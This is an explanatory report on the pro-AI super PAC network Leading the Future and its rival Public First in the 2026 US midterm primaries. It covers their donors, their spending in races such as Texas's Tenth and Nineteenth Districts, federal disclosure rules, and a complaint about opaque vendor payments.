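# Leading the Future's spending in the 2026 US midterm primaries

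## Super PACs, primaries and the dispute over who regulates AI

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that promotes light regulation of artificial intelligence under a single national law. It launched in August 2025, and its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. It spent about $37.6 million on federal races in the 2026 midterm elections, most of it in primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. It bought advertising for candidates of both parties and against a few others, chiefly Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Supporters of the network's aims argue that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Critics object that an industry is paying to choose its own regulators, mostly through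 advertisements that never mention AI. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also spent heavily. Its funds include money from the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

### What a super PAC may do

In 2026, federal law lets one person give up to $3,500 per election to a candidate and $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC). A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) guidance page *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The only donors barred from giving to one are foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations.

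In return, a super PAC may not give money to candidates or parties. It makes independent expenditures, paying for advertisements, mailings or canvassing that openly call for the election or defeat of a named candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2016) explains the ban on coordination as a guard against evasion of the cap on gifts to campaigns. If a campaign could tell a super PAC which advertisement it needed and when, the advertisement would work much like a gift. The two sides must not share certain information about strategy and timing, and deciding whether they have done so can be very complicated.

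This rule survived a change in the law during the 2026 campaign. On June 30 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* noted that other restrictions on coordinated spending still applied, so super PACs gained no new freedom to work with campaigns.

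Two court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible. In the first, *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held on January 21 that the government could not ban corporations from making independent expenditures. Congress may limit contributions to candidates because a candidate might return the favor, but the majority held that spending not coordinated with a candidate does not "give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." The ruling left the ban on corporate contributions to candidates in place, as the FEC notes in its summary of the case.

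Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning to donations. SpeechNow.org wanted to collect more than $5,000 a year from individual donors and spend all of it independently. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that only spends independently, so the government has no grounds to cap it. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* points out that this second ruling produced super PACs. In July 2010 the FEC told two organizations that, on this basis, they could raise unlimited money from companies as well as people.

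The trial court in the SpeechNow case had taken the opposite view. According to the FEC's account, it thought nominally independent groups were well placed to act as conduits for corruption, and it worried that rich donors would hide behind "dubious and misleading names." That concern applies to Leading the Future and Public First, because the committee names voters see at the end of their advertisements don't mention AI. Leading the Future spends through "American Mission" in Republican races and "Think Big" in Democratic ones, while Public First spends through "Defending Our Values" and "Jobs and Democracy."

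Both 2010 rulings upheld disclosure requirements, *Citizens United* by eight justices to one. A super PAC must name its donors and report its independent expenditures race by race. Once it has spent $10,000 on a contest, the FEC requires a report within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the vote, the deadline shortens to 24 hours, and each further $1,000 requires a new report. Journalists could therefore follow most of the 2026 spending almost as it happened.

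The commission could do little with these reports. It needs four members to act, and it fell below that number on May 1, 2025. A year later it still could not investigate, impose fines or write rules, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). The law remained in force. Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, stressed that the commission may enforce it once it has enough members again, and that the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. But the primaries took place without a working civil enforcer. A Senate committee advanced two nominees only on December 1, a month after the general election, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026).

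Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which works under looser disclosure rules. Like a super PAC, a politically active nonprofit of this type (a "501(c)(4)", after a section of the tax code) may raise unlimited money but may not give to federal candidates. However, the FEC does not normally treat it as a political committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has to disclose donors to the FEC only in connection with independent expenditures or with certain broadcasts that name a candidate shortly before an election. Build American AI can therefore campaign for a national AI law without naming its donors. Public First also has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's $20 million gift to it is publicly known because Anthropic announced it.

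### Why primaries

Americans usually elect a member of Congress in two steps. Each party's voters pick a nominee in a primary, and the nominees meet in the general election in November. In Texas and several other states, a candidate needs more than half the vote to win a primary. If no one does, the top two candidates meet in a runoff. After the Texas primary of March 3, 2026, 38 contests for state and federal office went to runoffs on May 26, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas 2026 primary runoff election results* (2026).

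Outside money can have the most influence in a seat that is both open and safe. A seat is open when the incumbent is not running, so no candidate starts with the incumbent's name recognition and donors. The House of Representatives had 56 open seats in 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas' 10th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Republican primary)*. A seat is safe when one party is almost certain to win it in November, so that party's primary voters effectively choose the winner. Far fewer people vote in the primary than in November, and they cannot choose by party label, which settles most votes in November, because all the candidates share it.

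The Nineteenth District of Texas, around Lubbock, was open and safely Republican. The eventual winner was a businessman named Tom Sell.

| Round in 2026 | Votes cast | Votes for Sell | Sell's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican primary, March 3 | 77,794 | 31,447 | 40.4% |
| Republican runoff, May 26 | 50,182 | 32,243 | 64.3% |
| General election, November 3 | 221,753 | 154,079 | 69.5% |

The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission stayed out of the first round, then spent some $579,000 on advertisements and text messages for Sell in the opening weeks of the runoff. That sum comes to about $11.50 per runoff voter, compared with about $2.60 if divided among the November voters. Sell would have lost the runoff if about 7,200 of his voters had switched sides, compared with some 43,000 in November.

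This arithmetic shows what money could do in such a race, but not whether it changed the result. Sell had taken more than twice the vote share of any rival before American Mission spent anything on him, and he might well have won the runoff without help.

Where a primary requires a majority, a small shift can also force a runoff. In the Tenth District, also open and safe, the network's candidate, Chris Gober, won the Republican primary outright with 38,410 of 74,947 votes, or 51.2 percent. If 937 of his voters had picked one of his nine opponents instead, he would have faced a runoff after twelve more weeks of campaigning. He would have been the strong favorite, since his nearest rival had 14 percent, but the runoff would have cost money and given the opposition a single candidate to support.

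### States, Congress and the patchwork

The donors' main demand was preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. States had moved on AI well before Congress. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Texas enacted its own AI law in June 2025, and in the same month New York's legislature passed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for the largest developers. The Congress that began in January 2025 had passed no general AI law by March 2026. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers AI-made sexual images published without consent, but hundreds of other AI bills had languished, according to The Texas Tribune.

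The industry calls the result a patchwork. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes its argument that fifty regimes would slow development and give China an edge, and that companies operating across state lines would struggle to know which rules apply. The point about compliance seems stronger. A developer offers much the same model everywhere, and if it cannot easily make a separate version for each state, the strictest state may end up setting the rule for all of them. How much state rules would help China depends on how burdensome they are. Having to publish a safety plan is a small burden for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but having to audit every hiring tool could be a serious one for a startup.

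Defenders of state action answer that state legislatures can set guardrails faster than a gridlocked Congress and fit them to local needs. Their best evidence is federal inaction, which also shows why the dispute is mainly about what would replace the state laws. Many people who now defend the states might accept preemption if it came with a demanding federal standard, but preemption with a weak standard, or none, would remove the only general AI rules the country has. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. Public First Action wants to keep state authority, protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and require developers of advanced systems to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

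In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to pass it as part of that year's budget bill. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, but a budget bill passed through a procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority. The House version, passed in May, barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Because reconciliation is reserved for taxing and spending, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal after a compromise with a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, fell through. Still, preemption failed even though Republicans controlled Congress and the bill needed only a simple majority.

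Leading the Future launched the following month. Stan describes the industry's election spending as a sequel to the Senate's decision. Donors who cannot get a law from one Congress can try to help elect a friendlier one. In 2026, the White House again asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. The Senate vote also showed that the donors could not rely on one party. Plenty of Republicans dislike federal interference with their states, and some said so in the primaries. Ben Bius, who finished second to Gober in the Tenth District, told Ballotpedia that Washington was proposing to override Texas rules that make data centers pay their own way, and accused "tech billionaires" of trying to buy the seat.

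### The Fairshake model

The network's work in both parties had a recent precedent in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group of super PACs, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections. Fairshake's chief spokesman, Josh Vlasto, became one of the two leaders of Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge amount of money, punishing candidates who favored regulation the industry disliked, and rewarding allies or possible allies in either party.

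Fairshake's money could influence politicians even before it was spent. Super PACs report their cash to the FEC, so politicians could look up how much Fairshake held and imagine it being spent against them in their own districts. Fairshake then made the threat believable by picking a few prominent targets. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman and critic of the industry, in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million to help a Republican, Bernie Moreno, unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It also spent about $10 million to support each of two friendly Democrats running for the Senate, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

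Very little of this advertising was about cryptocurrency. The ads against Porter accused her of misleading voters about who funded her campaigns, and those for Moreno focused on his life story. Fairshake could use whatever message would move votes in each race, without persuading anyone that digital currencies were good, because legislators would understand who had paid for the ads and why.

Porter and Brown both lost, but neither defeat is good evidence of the spending's effect. Porter was behind in the polls in a crowded field, and Brown was defending a seat in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11 points. That may not matter much for deterrence, because a legislator deciding how to vote on a bill needs only to suspect that the spending was decisive. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, made a similar point about the AI committees to The Texas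 Tribune, saying that policymakers who have seen an industry spend once and expect it to spend again will probably listen to it and may be afraid to cross it.

Leading the Future quickly copied most of Fairshake's approach. It raised more than $50 million by the end of 2025, said it would back candidates in both parties, and ran advertisements about subjects other than AI. But when Fairshake spent in 2024, few voters held strong views on cryptocurrency, so a candidate it attacked gained little by naming it. By 2026 many voters were angry about data centers and worried about their jobs, so a candidate could hope to gain support by criticizing an opponent for the AI industry's backing. In late October Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the committees had realized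 how far the public had turned against AI.

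## Who funded the network and its main opponent

Four people supplied almost all the money that outside donors gave to Leading the Future's federal committees. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million through their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million. All other donors on record gave a total of $850,000. The network has announced much larger totals, up to $140 million. The difference matters because when a campaign follows the Fairshake model, its influence depends partly on how much politicians believe it can spend.

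### The launch in August 2025

The network went public on August 25, 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) listed its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Fortune (2025) expected the group to side with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, whose approach to regulation favored private industry.

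Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, took charge of the network. According to Particle News, they planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and then move to federal races. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act two months earlier.

In the 2024 cycle, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs such as Fairshake and $7 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump group, according to the Brennan Center.

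OpenAI's role in founding the network is harder to establish. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, calls the network the "brainchild" of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief political strategist, and says that he and Vlasto had worked together on Fairshake. That history makes the claim plausible, but the claim comes from a press release attacking OpenAI and would be stronger if a less hostile source confirmed it.

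### The donors

The gifts to the lead committee appear in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 and its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the following quarter. NOTUS and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, report the gifts to the two party arms.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
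|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC (half each for Andreessen and Horowitz) | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| October 21, 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
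| By December 31, 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| February 11, 2026 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC (half each for Andreessen and Horowitz) | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| Total | | | $75,850,000 |

Conway and Lonsdale gave to the network's party-specific arms rather than to its lead committee, whose managers decide how to divide the money between the parties. Conway, a Democratic donor who supported Kamala Harris in 2024, gave to the arm for Democratic races. Lonsdale, who has often funded Republican groups and gave $1 million to Elon Musk's America PAC, gave to the arm for Republican races.

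No large gift seems to have followed the February payment. Leading the Future held $51.1 million at the end of March. It then sent $20 million to its two party arms and had $31 million left at mid-year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Those figures rule out another donation of $10 million or more in the second quarter. Citation Needed's list of top donors also ends with February.

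### Whose $50 million?

News reports differ on whether the a16z money came from the firm or from its founders. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* credited the February payment to both, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) named only the founders.

The filings show that each a16z contribution was a single $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, a company in Menlo Park, California. With each payment, Leading the Future also listed $12.5 million for Andreessen and $12.5 million for Horowitz, with the note "partnership attribution." These two entries divide the company's payment between its owners and do not record any extra money. The committee's 2025 contributions add up to the reported $50.1 million only if the a16z payment is counted once.

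The firm's $50 million is the same money as the founders' $25 million each, so adding the figures would count it twice. The filings list the two men as the donors but don't show whether they or the firm ultimately bore the cost.

### Was the February money new?

Leading the Future received only one contribution in the first quarter of 2026, the $25 million given on February 11. It also earned about $225,000 in bank interest. In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million to date, up from the $125 million it had claimed in January.

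The Tech Oversight Project (2026) objected the same day that the network was advertising $15 million in new fundraising when the money in the filing came from only two men. It also wrote that outsiders could not tell whether the money was additional or part of an earlier commitment.

The February payment was probably part of an earlier commitment, at least in large part. The announced total rose by about $15 million in a period when the lead committee alone received $25 million. Unless the network revised its figures, it must have counted at least about $10 million of the February payment before the money arrived. The size of the original pledges also supports this explanation. The Brennan Center wrote that the Brockmans had committed "another $50 million," which implies that Andreessen and Horowitz had promised the same amount. Their August and February payments would fulfill that promise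 exactly.

The February payment raised the committee's cash from $39 million at the start of the year to $51 million at the end of March, even after $13 million in transfers to affiliates. The payment was a second installment from the same two donors, though a reader of the April announcement could easily have thought that support was spreading.

### The Brockmans and OpenAI

The Brockmans had no record of political giving near this scale. Greg Brockman has said he began getting involved in politics in 2025. In September, the month of their gifts to Leading the Future, the couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump. Field reported in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman Donates $25 Million to Pro-Trump Super PAC* that this was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in six months. Field also noted that the Trump administration had supported the AI industry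 and opposed state regulation of it. Leading the Future took the same side, which is perhaps the best evidence of what the couple wanted from both gifts. Brockman said he gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity.

Leading the Future never received a second $25 million that it expected from the Brockmans. The network had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and in February it told *The New York Times* that the rest would arrive by the end of March. The filing for that quarter shows no gift from the Brockmans, and *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that none came in the next quarter either. In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time." He did not announce this publicly, and the *Times* first reported it on September 30.

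Reports that the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $50 million count pledged money as paid. The mistake is easy to make because the couple did give $50 million in political donations in September 2025, but half of it went to MAGA Inc.

In the same message Brockman said he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting its staff. OpenAI employees had criticized his donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In May he had told an interviewer that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance later claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind, and his message supports the claim about inside pressure.

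OpenAI as a company denies any connection. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote in a blog post ten days before Brockman's message. Lehane had already said of the network, "That's not OpenAI." The Tech Oversight Project called this a lie, arguing that OpenAI's strategist conceived the super PAC and OpenAI's president launched and funded it.

The filings support OpenAI's position on direct payments. Perplexity is the only AI company among the donors in the table, and OpenAI gave nothing in its own name. But the filings don't establish who planned the network, and Build American AI, the nonprofit arm, could accept corporate money without naming the donor. A politician deciding whether to oppose the network would also have had good reason to consider a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, whether he gave it as an individual or on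 the company's behalf.

### From $140 million to $76 million

The network counted pledges as well as money received in the amounts it said it had "raised". At the launch, about three-quarters of its $100 million had been pledged but not yet received, since the lead committee had taken in only $25.1 million by then. Two pledges of $50 million each, one from the a16z founders and one from the Brockmans, would account for the full $100 million.

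By January the network said it had raised $125 million and held $70 million in cash. Those figures combined its super PACs and nonprofit groups, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found that the super PACs' filings showed only $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand.

A pledge cannot be cash on hand, so the missing $20 million in cash must have been held by groups that do not report to the FEC, presumably mainly Build American AI. The gap in money raised was much larger, about $74 million. If nonprofits had raised all of that, they would have had to spend more than $50 million between August and New Year to have only $20 million left. It seems far more likely that the $125 million included the $50 million still unpaid on the two big pledges. On that assumption, the figures divide as follows, in millions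 of dollars.

| Announcement | Total announced | Gifts received by the federal committees | Unpaid pledges | Remainder, probably nonprofit and state groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 125 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| April 2026 | 140 | 76 | 25 | 39 |

Only the first two columns of figures come from announcements and filings. The unpaid pledges are based on the two commitments of $50 million, and the remainder is calculated by subtraction. Still, the January row fits the cash figures well, because nonprofits that had taken in about $24 million could plausibly have had $20 million left.

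If the April row is right, the announced total already included the whole February payment, and the $15 million of new money went to groups that don't have to name their donors. The new money would then be harder to trace than the Tech Oversight Project supposed. The nonprofit's annual IRS return should eventually provide a check, since it must include total revenue, but not donors' names.

Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million for the federal committees' receipts counts $5 million twice. The total includes $75.1 million for Leading the Future, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission, but Leading the Future transferred $5 million to Think Big in December 2025. Without that transfer, the total is about $75.8 million, which matches the sum of the individual gifts. This is the best figure for what outside donors gave to the committees that could openly support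 or oppose federal candidates.

The network probably did not lose any races for lack of the Brockmans' missing $25 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. By October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was not working.

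### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First in 2025 in response to Leading the Future. Carson told NOTUS in January 2026 that Leading the Future would struggle despite its wealth because everyone already had a view of AI and the industry could not "co-opt a complacent public."

Both networks have one arm for each party. In the Public First network, Carson leads the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and Stewart leads the Republican arm, Defending Our Values. A third super PAC, also named Public First, collects donations and passes most of them to the party arms. It registered on December 12, 2025, according to Citation Needed.

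The main difference between the two networks is that Leading the Future's central committee is a super PAC, while Public First's central body is the nonprofit Public First Action, which need not name its donors. Voters can therefore learn less about who funds Public First's advertisements. By September 30, 2026, Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, shows that $15.4 million of this, about 74 percent, came directly from Public First Action. The FEC report lists the nonprofit as the donor but does not list the nonprofit's own donors.

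Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argued that secrecy may be tolerable when a nonprofit does policy work, but is a problem when it funds super PACs, which would otherwise have to identify their donors. The criticism is fair, and awkward for a movement that asks AI companies to be more open. Leading the Future's super PACs did better because their money came from named donors, though its own nonprofit is as opaque as Public First Action.

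### Anthropic's money and its limits

Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which gave its first $20 million in February 2026. Explaining the gift, Anthropic said it wanted targeted rules for the most pressing dangers, such as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and argued that good governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Critics suspect that the policies would benefit its business. Anthropic replied that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that the rules would not hold back smaller competitors. That answers the charge of shutting out startups, but the company could still gain in other ways, for example if its large rivals had to spend money to comply with rules it already follows.

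In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the terms of Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action barred spending it on campaign advertisements. Neither organization had disclosed the restriction, though many people had assumed the money would pay for such advertisements and prominent news articles had said it would fund the super PACs. Public First had some reason not to correct the mistake, since a super PAC network benefits from being thought to have $20 million to spend on elections.

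On July 21 Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for Public First Action, bringing its total to $40 million. This time it publicly stated the limits on its gifts. Both were for public education and policy work, and the group could not use either to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

How much this restriction matters depends on how much other money Public First Action had. At the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million and attributed the surge to a backlash against the pro-AI super PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. The total is the group's own figure and, like Leading the Future's totals, might include promises. If it is right, other donors had supplied about $60 million, much more than the nonprofit needed for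 its transfers to the super PACs, so it could keep to Anthropic's terms without much difficulty. If Anthropic paid for educational work that the group would have done anyway, its gifts freed more of the other donors' money for elections; otherwise, they added nothing to the election budget. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without the nonprofit's accounts.

Anthropic's executives and staff also gave personal money, without the company's restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on May 4, 2026. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900 in June, and Jan Leike, another staff member, gave $400,000. Citation Needed's *Public First* counts $3.15 million in total from people at Anthropic. That is nearly two-thirds of the $4.9 million this super PAC had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer.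 Other large individual gifts included $500,000 from Michael Cohen of the University of California and $250,000 from an employee of Google DeepMind.

In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC separate from Public First. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions, which are meant for candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

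Citation Needed reports that the Public First super PACs received $12.9 million and made $23.3 million in independent expenditures. They cannot have spent so much more than they received, so the receipts figure evidently omits much of the money Public First Action sent them. The spending figure is a better measure of the network's size, though it may be somewhat low. Transformer's count, which runs to December 1, puts spending by Jobs and Democracy alone at $18.5 million, compared with $16 million in Citation Needed's count. Adding Defending Our Values' $7.4 million would bring Public First's spending on federal candidates to about $26 million, some $12 million less than Leading the Future's. Public First also concentrated its money on far fewer races, 14 compared with Leading the Future's 50.

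## How money moves from donors to advertisements

Leading the Future took in nearly all of the network's disclosed money but reported no independent expenditures. It transferred $40 million to Think Big and American Mission, which bought most of the election advertising, almost entirely through two newly registered companies. Anyone tracing a donation to an advertisement has to read the filings of at least two committees, and those filings don't show where the money went after it reached the two companies.

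### The committees and what they disclose

| Group | What it does | Where it reports | Independent expenditures in federal races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Collects donations and funds the other groups | FEC | None |
| Think Big | Works in Democratic races | FEC | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Works in Republican races | FEC | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favor data centers | FEC | $2.5 million |
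| American Mission Florida | Works in Florida's race for governor | Florida Division of Elections | None |
| Build American AI | Runs issue advertising and organizing | Internal Revenue Service | None reported |

The spending figures are Citation Needed's totals for the whole cycle. The first four groups are super PACs, and the network could legally have run all their advertising through one of them. Because it splits the work by party, a Democrat can benefit from a committee that has never helped a Republican, and viewers can't tell from the name at the end of the advertisement that the network has another committee supporting Republicans.

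The separation is limited. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is Think Big's treasurer, and Britney Gonzalez is treasurer of both American Mission and Leading the Future. The two arms' websites carried nearly identical mission statements with the party changed, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed with the FEC by Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group that presses for strict enforcement of campaign finance law.

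Leading the Future always gave the two arms equal amounts. Transformer's tracker shows $5 million to each on December 15, 2025, and again on February 24, 2026. Axios reported that each then received $10 million in the second quarter.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the lead committee had paid out about $52 million by early November. About $12 million of that did not go to the two main arms. Some of it funded American Mission Florida, which had no other donor when Campaign Legal Center checked in April. Building the Future reported no outside donations, so its $2.5 million presumably came from Leading the Future too. Building the Future began running advertisements only in mid-October 2026, and a committee that starts that late can do most of its work before its first list of donors is due.

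Leading the Future gave $500,000 to the nonprofit Build American AI on October 9, 2025. The gift is public only because the super PAC had to report it. Build American AI's advertisements may mention candidates and comment on their record on AI. The nonprofit generally does not have to report these advertisements to the FEC if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" (NOTUS, 2026).

### From a donor to a Texas primary

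Chris Gober's campaign in the Tenth District of Texas is a good example because it was the first that American Mission supported. At the end of January 2026, the network told NOTUS that it had entered only two congressional races, supporting Gober and opposing Bores. American Mission works only in Republican races, so all its election spending up to then must have been for Gober.

| Date | Transaction | When it appeared in FEC filings |
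|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | A16Z Capital Management gives Leading the Future $25 million | January 30, 2026 |
| December 15, 2025 | Leading the Future gives American Mission $5 million | January 30, 2026 |
| January 20, 2026 | American Mission pays Summit Ridge Media Group $354,025 to produce and place advertising for Gober | Due within 48 hours of the advertising's release |
| Not public | Summit Ridge pays the firms that did the work | Not reported |

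The donation took more than five months to appear in a filing. Because 2025 had no federal general election, Leading the Future could wait until the end of January 2026 to report everything it had received since August. News coverage of the launch had already named Andreessen Horowitz as a backer, so an attentive voter might have known the firm was involved, but the filing supplied the amount and the date.

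American Mission also disclosed its donors on January 30. Until then, a voter who saw its name on an advertisement and looked it up could learn how much it was spending on Gober but not who was funding it. From that date, a voter could use the filings to trace the money for the advertisement from American Mission back to Leading the Future and its donors. This was 32 days before the March 3 primary, which is reasonably good disclosure by the standards of American elections.

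Andreessen and Horowitz gave their second $25 million on February 11, and the second transfer to American Mission followed on February 24. Both fell in a quarter that ended four weeks after Texans voted, so Leading the Future's report for that quarter came too late to inform their votes.

The $354,025 cannot be traced to a particular donor. Leading the Future had pooled the gifts from A16Z Capital Management, the Brockmans and Perplexity before the December transfer, so there is no more reason to attribute Gober's advertisement to Andreessen and Horowitz than to the Brockmans. American Mission also had $250,000 from Joe Lonsdale's company.

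Lonsdale's gift may have paid for the first advertisement. American Mission recorded a $235,000 payment to Summit Ridge on December 12, three days before the $5 million arrived, and the Lonsdale money was its only other income that year. Alternatively, American Mission may have ordered the advertising before it had the cash, since the date reported on the FEC's form can be that of either the payment or the obligation to pay.

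Super PACs report individual expenditures much sooner than they report their donors. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) for Kevin Hern of Oklahoma lists payments of $101,980 on June 5 and $118,636 on June 8. The advertising and text messages went out on June 9, and the super PAC filed its report the next evening. American Mission (2026) paid $276,803 on July 22 for advertising for Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, released it on July 24 and filed its report on July 26. The filing deadline is counted from the day the public first sees the material, so a payment may be several days old when it is reported.

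Each form lists the candidate, the amount, a purpose such as "media placement," whether the spending supported or opposed the candidate, and the payee. In both cases the payee was Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, whose address was a rented mailbox in Reno, Nevada.

### Two companies registered on the same day

On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate American Mission and Think Big, alleging that they hid whom they were paying. By the end of April, Think Big had paid $6.5 million to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, 96.8 percent of everything it had spent. American Mission had paid $4.15 million to Summit Ridge. Campaign Legal Center gives American Mission's share as 94.4 percent, but it is 95.1 percent with some small overhead payments that figure leaves out.

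Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and both use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website. Together they supposedly provided polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages, website services and several kinds of consulting, an unusual range for firms a few weeks old. No other federal committee had reported paying either company. Summit Ridge's only other known client was American Mission Florida.

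Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The committee does not usually have to name subcontractors. If a super PAC hires an advertising agency and the agency hires a film crew, the super PAC reports only the agency. The FEC set out this exception in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. It relied on the fact that the campaign's agency was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

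Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail all three tests, so the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work. It cites three earlier cases in which the FEC took action over payments routed through a vendor:

- Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid its suppliers through a firm that one of its own officials had started.
- Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign paid a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke through its media firm, and Jenkins admitted that he wanted to keep the company's name off his reports.
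- Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support.

Lantern and Summit Ridge registered in the same state on the same day, and each then worked for one arm of the same network. This is good evidence that they have a common origin. The mailboxes are weaker evidence, since American Mission also uses a private mailbox. A new firm may also start with only one client without being a front.

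Leading the Future, the lead committee, named its pollster, Schoen Survey Research, and its law firm, Wiley Rein, in its year-end filing. Think Big spent about $600,000 on polling through April, but Lantern is the only name listed on those payments. The network evidently could report a pollster by name when it paid one directly.

Campaign Legal Center has no document showing who owns or runs either company. In the Stockman and Bachmann cases, someone with an official position in the campaign also ran the vendor. In the Jenkins case, the hidden supplier had worked for the campaign without the media firm's involvement. In its complaint about Think Big and American Mission, Campaign Legal Center infers a similar relationship from dates, addresses and client lists. That evidence may justify an investigation, which requires only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred, but it probably would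 not prove one.

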